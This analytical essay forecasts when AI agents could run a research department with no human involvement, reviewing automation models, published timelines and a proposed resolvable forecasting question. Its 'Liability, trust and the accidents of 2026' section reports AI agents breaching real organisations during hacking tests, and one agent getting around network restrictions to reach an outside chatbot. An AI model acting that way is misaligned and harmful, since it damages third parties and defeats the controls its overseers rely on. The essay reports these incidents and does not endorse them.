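Even at 99% automation, the laboratory employs more than twice as many people as it did at the start. Headcount alone could therefore mislead, because it can be well above its starting level shortly before automation removes nearly all the research jobs.

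Real teams may never start to shrink. If companies stop adopting AI before it does enough of the work, the team grows and stays large. When Fourie assumed that adoption would settle between 80% and 100%, team size peaked and then fell in only half of his simulations. He found no detectable effect of AI on team sizes up to the end of 2025, but few researchers used coding agents before then, so the data are not evidence against the model.

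Fourie's model ends with a team of one because he adds the leader to his formula by assumption, so the number can't fall to zero. The model therefore doesn't predict that somebody has to stay. Output in the model is proportional to the leader's judgement, so if an agent with half her judgement took her place, the laboratory would produce half as much. That could still be a functional department. The company could also copy the agent, which it can't do with a person, and two such laboratories would match the original's output if there were enough chips for both.

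### From 99% to all of it

Forecasters disagree widely about how long research would take to go from 99% automatable to fully automated. Some expect it to take about a day, arguing that companies will already have reorganised their research around agents and will need to do little more than switch on a better model.

Critics reply that no business changes so quickly. Employment law can make large redundancies take six months, and staff resist losing their jobs, so the critics think AI will need at least a decade or so to take over work it can already do. For example, they say existing AI could do nearly all the legal work of transferring a house to a new owner, but law firms haven't replaced their staff.

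Both sides could be right about different kinds of work, depending on what the remaining 1% contains. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, considers AI systems that can propose experiments but not run them, or can run them but not get permission from regulators. He accepts that such a small gap could hold back progress a great deal. The next model might quickly supply a missing skill, such as noticing a suspicious result, but a better model may make no difference for years if what is missing is a regulator's permission.

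Karnofsky adds that extreme automation of a fairly small set of activities could be enough for the large effects he has in mind. One department would be enough to make the claim about 2036 true, and that department could be new. A company that staffed a new department with agents wouldn't have to make anyone redundant, so employment law and resistance from staff would hardly slow it down. The critics' estimate of about a decade is therefore better evidence about how long a whole industry would take than about how long the first department would take.

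The length of the gap between agents being good enough and the department opening still affects how soon agents have to reach that point. The department has to open by the end of 2035, so they have almost until then if the gap is a day, but only until the end of 2030 if it is five years.

#### Would other jobs go first?

Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, who founded a start-up that aims to automate work, doubt that AI will automate research before everything else. In 2025 they asked GPT-4.5 to sort the tasks in 12 research occupations by whether they need only abstract reasoning, complex computer use or physical presence. They concluded that much of research involves more than reasoning. To automate all of it, AI would have to operate ordinary software, coordinate with human teams, complete long projects and handle equipment. They argue that AI with all these skills would already have taken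 over a wide range of more routine jobs.

This argument is good for research in general but weaker for AI research, where a department without people is most likely to come first. AI research needs little physical work, and a department staffed only by agents has no human team to coordinate with. Companies may also automate research before easier jobs because it is worth more to them. But any department has to see long projects through. If, in the early 2030s, agents still can't do an ordinary office job for a year without help, we should doubt that they could run a research department for a year.

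### Liability, trust and the accidents of 2026

A company whose agents need no help may still want a person to answer for them, because its directors have legal duties and its customers and insurers may prefer to deal with someone who can be at fault. Inc. Russia reports a Drexel University professor's view that this puts the supervisor in an awkward position. AI can work reliably for months, so she gets used to checks that rarely change anything, yet everyone expects her to step in and take responsibility when the system fails. Even if she contributes almost nothing to the research, a better model won't necessarily remove the wish to have someone responsible.

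Trust became a more practical problem in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests. Pistillo and colleagues list similar incidents at Google and Meta and note that all the incidents began with AI systems the companies were using internally.

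OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models after further incidents, the Associated Press reported. That month, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, according to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

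The pauses show that competition isn't all that matters to these companies. They are evidently willing to give up some speed when agents get out of control, and a company willing to do that is unlikely to remove the last person from its most powerful research department. But the early pauses lasted only weeks, and METR still found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

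Accidents can also be a reason to give people less to do. Pistillo and colleagues warn that companies may let agents shut down suspicious work themselves because human reviews are slow. A person who responds within hours offers little protection against an agent that can do harm within minutes.

A department with weaker agents, no internet access and a modest budget would be easier to trust, and it could be a better candidate for the first to run without people than the main research department of a leading AI company. But isolation isn't completely reliable. In one of the September incidents, an OpenAI agent got around network restrictions to reach an outside chatbot.

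### Why choose zero over one?

Saving a salary is a poor reason to remove the last person. Chen and colleagues report that their agents cost about $4 an hour, so running one non-stop for a year costs roughly $35,000. An hour a month from a researcher at $150 an hour adds $1,800 a year. In a large department, the person's share of the cost can be even smaller. If a company spends $100 million a year on computing and pays one person $500,000 to direct it, she covers her cost by making the results half a percent more valuable.

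A department without people would also compete with departments that had the same agents and one person. A sensible person would leave the agents alone whenever they knew better, as a human partner does with a chess computer. The person would make the department worse only by overruling or delaying good decisions. Delay could be a serious problem, because someone who works 40 hours a week is absent 76% of the time, but the company could let the agents carry on during those absences or employ several people in shifts.

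A company that only wants the best results will probably keep at least one person in the department long after it could manage without anyone. A department with no people is more likely where someone wants one for its own sake. A start-up might run one to advertise its agents, or a university might run one to study it. An owner might also set one up with a prepaid budget and then lose interest.

Running many departments at once could have the same effect. A company with 10,000 small departments of agents would need about 67 full-time people to give each department an hour a month. It might check a sample instead, and thousands of departments could then go a year without any human attention. On the strictest reading of "zero humans", those departments still wouldn't qualify if the company kept staff on call for all of them.

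A single department built purely as a demonstration would count if it worked. Outsiders would have to use its results because they were useful, not just write about them because no human had been involved. Its founders could watch, but they couldn't be ready to step in if it failed, which would be hard for anyone whose reputation depended on it.

Several groups would probably try, and only one would have to succeed. If 50 groups each had an independent 5% chance of keeping a department without people going for a year, there would be a 92% chance that at least one would succeed. The chance would be lower if most of the groups used the same model, because their departments would tend to fail for the same reasons.

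## What the forecasts predict

The 5% chance in that example is invented, and published forecasts don't include a real one. The best-known forecasters have mostly estimated when an AI system will have a certain ability, not whether anyone would then run a department without people.

Two of the dates come from people inside AI companies. In May 2026 Clark estimated when a model might build its own successor, and OpenAI is targeting March 2028 for an automated researcher. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, revises its dates every few months. Its latest revision is *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November.

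Other forecasts combine the views of many people. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) surveyed a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction. The website Metaculus pools predictions from anyone who takes part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 results of AI Impacts' survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. The table also includes Cotra and Lee, who disagree about when AI could survive without people.

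| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability | Functions it covers | Does it imply a zero-human department? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | A frontier model can train its successor by itself | 30% by the end of 2027, at least 60% by the end of 2028 | Execution and review, and probably some direction-setting | No, it is a capability |
| OpenAI | It has an automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028, with no probability | Execution and some direction-setting | No, people may still take part |
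| AI Futures Project | Automated coder: a company would rather lose its programmers than its coding AI | Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 in April | Part of execution | No |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Execution, review and direction-setting | No, but it would show that one is probably possible |
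| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 | The skills for all four | No, it is a capability |
| Metaculus | The first general AI system passes a set of tests | Median of October 2032 | None directly | No |
| AI Impacts | Machines can do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply | Median of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, in 2023 | The skills for all four | No, both are capabilities |
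| Cotra and Lee | AI can survive and grow with no people anywhere | Cotra: over 50% within 10 years. Lee: under 10% within 20 years | All four, and the whole supply chain | No, but it would show that one is possible |

### Abilities and targets

Clark's two estimates imply that if no model can build its successor by the end of 2027, there is at least a 43% chance that one will in 2028 (0.3 divided by 0.7). He allows more time because he thinks AI research needs some creativity that models haven't yet shown in a major way. If no model succeeds by the end of 2028, Clark would conclude that today's technology has a fundamental flaw that only human invention can fix. So we can't assume that most of his remaining 40% falls in 2029 or 2030.

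Clark expects that within a year or two somebody will show a model training its successor, at least with a model well behind the frontier. This cheaper version may come before a frontier one, and it would still be relevant to the claim about 2036, because a small department with a modest budget would be enough to make that claim true.

The AI researcher Herbie Bradley disagrees with parts of Clark's argument. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, Bradley expects models to take over the work of junior research scientists, but not to develop a coherent long-term research agenda. If he is right, carrying out the research could be fully automated while people still decide what to pursue.

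OpenAI's date is a target, and a company may set an ambitious target without expecting to meet it. OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards this one, according to the Indian Express. It also says it has met an earlier target, an automated research intern by September 2026, although its agents still often needed help from people. It could likewise meet its 2028 target with people still in the department.

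Pistillo and colleagues write that frontier AI companies expect to complete the handoff to agents between 2027 and 2028. This would be the most relevant forecast available if the companies had said so in those terms, but OpenAI's published target doesn't go that far.

### Replacing programmers, then researchers

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The group's dates moved slightly earlier again in August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035.

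The simplest method the AI Futures Project used in August shows how much these dates depend on a few guesses. It extrapolates *u*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that *u* was 2, that *u* − 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a *u* of 20. On those estimates, *u* − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so an automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

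Kokotajlo considered 1.04 roughly the lowest plausible value for *u*. From that value, *u* − 1 must double 8.9 times, which moves the date to spring 2030. A doubling time of three and a half months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, would instead bring his median estimate forward to late 2027. The group warns that the staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

An automated coder would cover only part of execution. It could write the attention code, but it might be bad at deciding which version to test or noticing that the test contracts were odd.

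The superhuman AI researcher is a much more relevant milestone. Like the automated coder, it is a form of Cotra's parity, which is usually weak evidence that a department could do without people. But this milestone requires AI to be worth more than a team of the world's best researchers working without AI. Such teams ran good departments before AI agents existed, so agents that outperform them could presumably run a functional one too. In practice, though, a company can keep both the researchers and the agents.

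In August, Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than his colleagues did, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, he and his colleagues all thought one would probably arrive in 2027. They changed their forecasts mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lifland and colleagues calculated from its findings that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, there had been less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by November.

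They then estimated the date in several ways. Extrapolating the recent improvement in AI's research taste gave July or September 2027, and extrapolating staff reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Extrapolating Anthropic's automation levels gave late 2027, although none of the rated work is fully autonomous yet. Keeping only the runs of their main model that matched METR's finding gave a median of February 2027.

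These methods roughly agree, but that is less reassuring because much of the data comes from one company. Three methods also agreed in August, which gave Kokotajlo some confidence, but three months later the group was looking for what had gone wrong with its model. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), agrees with many of METR's conclusions but thinks it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research.

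Other observers are more cautious. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that agents there can reliably complete only much shorter tasks than benchmark trends suggest, and that at OpenAI the gap grew between June and October. Naam's evidence has the advantage of coming from real work, but it also reflects which tasks staff choose to hand over.

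The group's record is mixed. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. By November they thought AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Opinion elsewhere has also changed quickly. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) concluded that full automation of AI research before 2028 would probably require a breakthrough that departed from the existing trend.

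The AI Futures dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. But the group is calling for a pause, and companies have already held back some training. The chance that these events happen by a given date must therefore be lower than the published figure, though a pause of a year or two would still leave plenty of time before 2036.

### How wording changes the answer

In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer for a 50% chance was 2047. The median was 2116, 69 years later, for a similar question about when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply.

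If an occupation is a set of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the date for occupations shouldn't be later than the date for tasks. AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions, so slow adoption by companies, which people sometimes give as the explanation, probably doesn't account for the gap. A more likely explanation is that people who were asked about occupations had first considered particular ones, such as surgeon, and so had specific difficulties in mind.

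Neither answer therefore predicts when employers would stop using people, which could be later still. The answers are also old, and such answers can change fast. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for tasks became 13 years earlier and the date for occupations 48 years earlier.

Wording affects the Forecasting Research Institute's results too. Its expert panel gave a median 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The median date of 2050 applies only if that happens, so the panel's answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The institute also set a very high bar by requiring the AI to beat most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, including law and accounting. A department that studies attention methods does not need that breadth. The institute added in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the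 Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

As of 26 July, the median Metaculus forecast was October 2032 for the first general AI system and August 2028 for a "weakly general" one. Both forecasts predate METR's report and may have changed since. To count as general, a system must pass a long conversation test and assemble a model car from instructions, among other things. Agents could run a software laboratory for years without being able to build a model car, and they could also pass every test but still be bad at choosing research problems.

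### AI that needs nobody anywhere

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI, which could maintain itself and keep growing if every human died, is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

The forecasts disagree mostly about robots. Six years ago, Lee saw small delivery robots working well on a university campus and expected them to be everywhere soon. They still aren't, probably because of repair costs, reliability and thin profits. He also points out that human hands are full of touch sensors and that human bodies can work for decades, while a robot is of little use if its elbow motor fails after a week. He expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many physical jobs and keep a person for the rest.

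Cotra thinks robots are held back more by their AI than by their hardware, so better AI could quickly make existing designs useful. If makers built 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled production every year, they would have built about 5 million in total after nine years and 160 million after 14. At that rate, they could reach the millions of robots Cotra has in mind by 2036, but not the 100 million to a billion that Lee talks about.

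Self-sufficient AI is much harder to achieve than a department without people, because such a department can buy its chips and electricity from companies that employ people. Self-sufficient AI would have to do all the work of those companies, including the jobs that nobody has found it profitable to automate.

Self-sufficient AI could presumably also run a research department, so Cotra's forecast implies at least a 50% chance that agents could run one in about ten years. Lee's forecast implies much less about departments, because he thinks an AI system could make all of a society's high-level decisions a decade or more before robots can do all its physical work. Someone could share his doubts about robots and still expect an AI laboratory to run without people by 2036.

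Cotra (2026) also responded to METR's findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, pointing out that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She hadn't seen the unredacted report.

### Three probabilities

The claim about 2036 requires three things, and we can estimate a probability for each:

1. **Capability.** Agents that could run a functional department exist in time. With a one-year minimum, that means by the end of 2035.
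2. **Removal.** If such agents exist, at least one organisation removes everyone from a department, or opens one with nobody in it.
3. **Result.** If an organisation does that, the department is functional for a year, and its attributed human hours for the four functions are still zero after a full count.

Multiplying the three gives the probability of the claim. The numbers in the table are illustrations, not estimates.

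| Illustration | Capability | Removal | Result | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.14 |
| Optimistic | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.65 |

The sceptic in this example thinks capable agents are likely, but that companies will want to keep someone in charge and that most departments described as having no people will turn out to have some. The optimist expects so many groups to try that one will almost certainly run a department with no people at all.

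Nearly all the published forecasts are about the first probability, that capable agents will exist, but it has little effect on the final answer. If the sceptic and the optimist were both certain of it, her answer would rise only from 14% to 20%, and the optimist's from 65% to 72%. They disagree mainly about what organisations will do and what auditors would find, which the forecasts above barely cover. If all three probabilities were equal, each would have to be above 79% for the claim to be more likely than not.

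If agents become capable earlier, the second number also rises, because organisations have more time to try. Suppose the sceptic's 70% consists of a 40% chance that capable agents arrive by the end of 2030 and a 30% chance that they arrive in the following five years. She puts the probability that somebody would remove everyone at 0.65 in the first case and 0.3 in the second, and the weighted average is her 0.5. If she then read the latest AI Futures forecasts and moved the whole 70% to before 2031, her final answer would rise from 14% to 18%.

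AI systems may eventually help with these estimates. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions. But the questions about removal and result are conditional, meaning they depend on something else happening first. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago.

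### A question that forecasters could answer

It would be better to ask forecasters directly about an R&D department without people. Even vague predictions can be made testable. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* did this for Anthropic's expectation of "powerful AI". The question would need careful wording, though, as Astral Codex Ten complains that people on prediction markets constantly try to game the rules for deciding the answer.

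A fair question could read: "Will an R&D department anywhere in the world work for 12 consecutive months, ending by 31 December 2036, with no person performing execution, review, direction-setting or authorisation for it?" The answer would be yes if the department met all of these criteria:

1. **Research.** Its work is novel, creative, uncertain, systematic and reproducible, as the OECD requires, but the ideas may come from machines.
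2. **People counted.** Its attributed human hours for the four functions are zero. The count includes contractors, volunteers, staff of other departments, people who label data to its instructions, and people hidden behind a supplier's "automated" service. Nobody is on call.
3. **People not counted.** Founders may write a short charter and grant a budget before the 12 months begin. The department may buy electricity, computing, repairs at shared facilities, and data that would have existed without it. Journal referees, regulators and users of its results don't count.
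4. **Function.** At least three organisations with no financial tie to the department use its results. At least one of those results comes from a problem that the agents chose during the 12 months. The agents also repair their own failures, and if a person steps in, the 12 months start again.
5. **Evidence.** Independent auditors inspect payroll, payments to suppliers, login records and the list of actions that need approval. They tell the department nothing until the 12 months are over, because their advice would be a form of review. They publish their findings by 31 December 2037.
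6. **Default.** If no audit confirms all this by then, the answer is no.

Requiring three outside users is arbitrary and would be unfair to a department that did excellent basic research in a tiny field. The default would also count a secret department as a no, even though a leading AI company might have good commercial reasons for secrecy. The probability of a yes is therefore somewhat lower than the probability that the claim is true.

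The second criterion would rule out a department whose company pays people to read suspicious transcripts of its agents' work, even just 50 a week. That is strict, but those people are reviewing the agents' conduct. A department could still meet the criterion if its data centre's owner could cut off the power, as long as nobody's job included watching the department.

Forecasters should answer two other questions alongside the main one. The first uses the looser reading, which allows a person to spend up to 12 hours a year approving costly decisions, and allows staff to be on call as long as nobody calls them. The second is whether an independent removal test will show by the same date that some department could work for a year without its people, even if they later return. A forecaster who answered 20% to the main question, 50% to the looser one and 80% to the last would expect capable agents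 but doubt that anyone will let them work entirely alone. One who answered 20% to all three would doubt that the agents will be capable enough.
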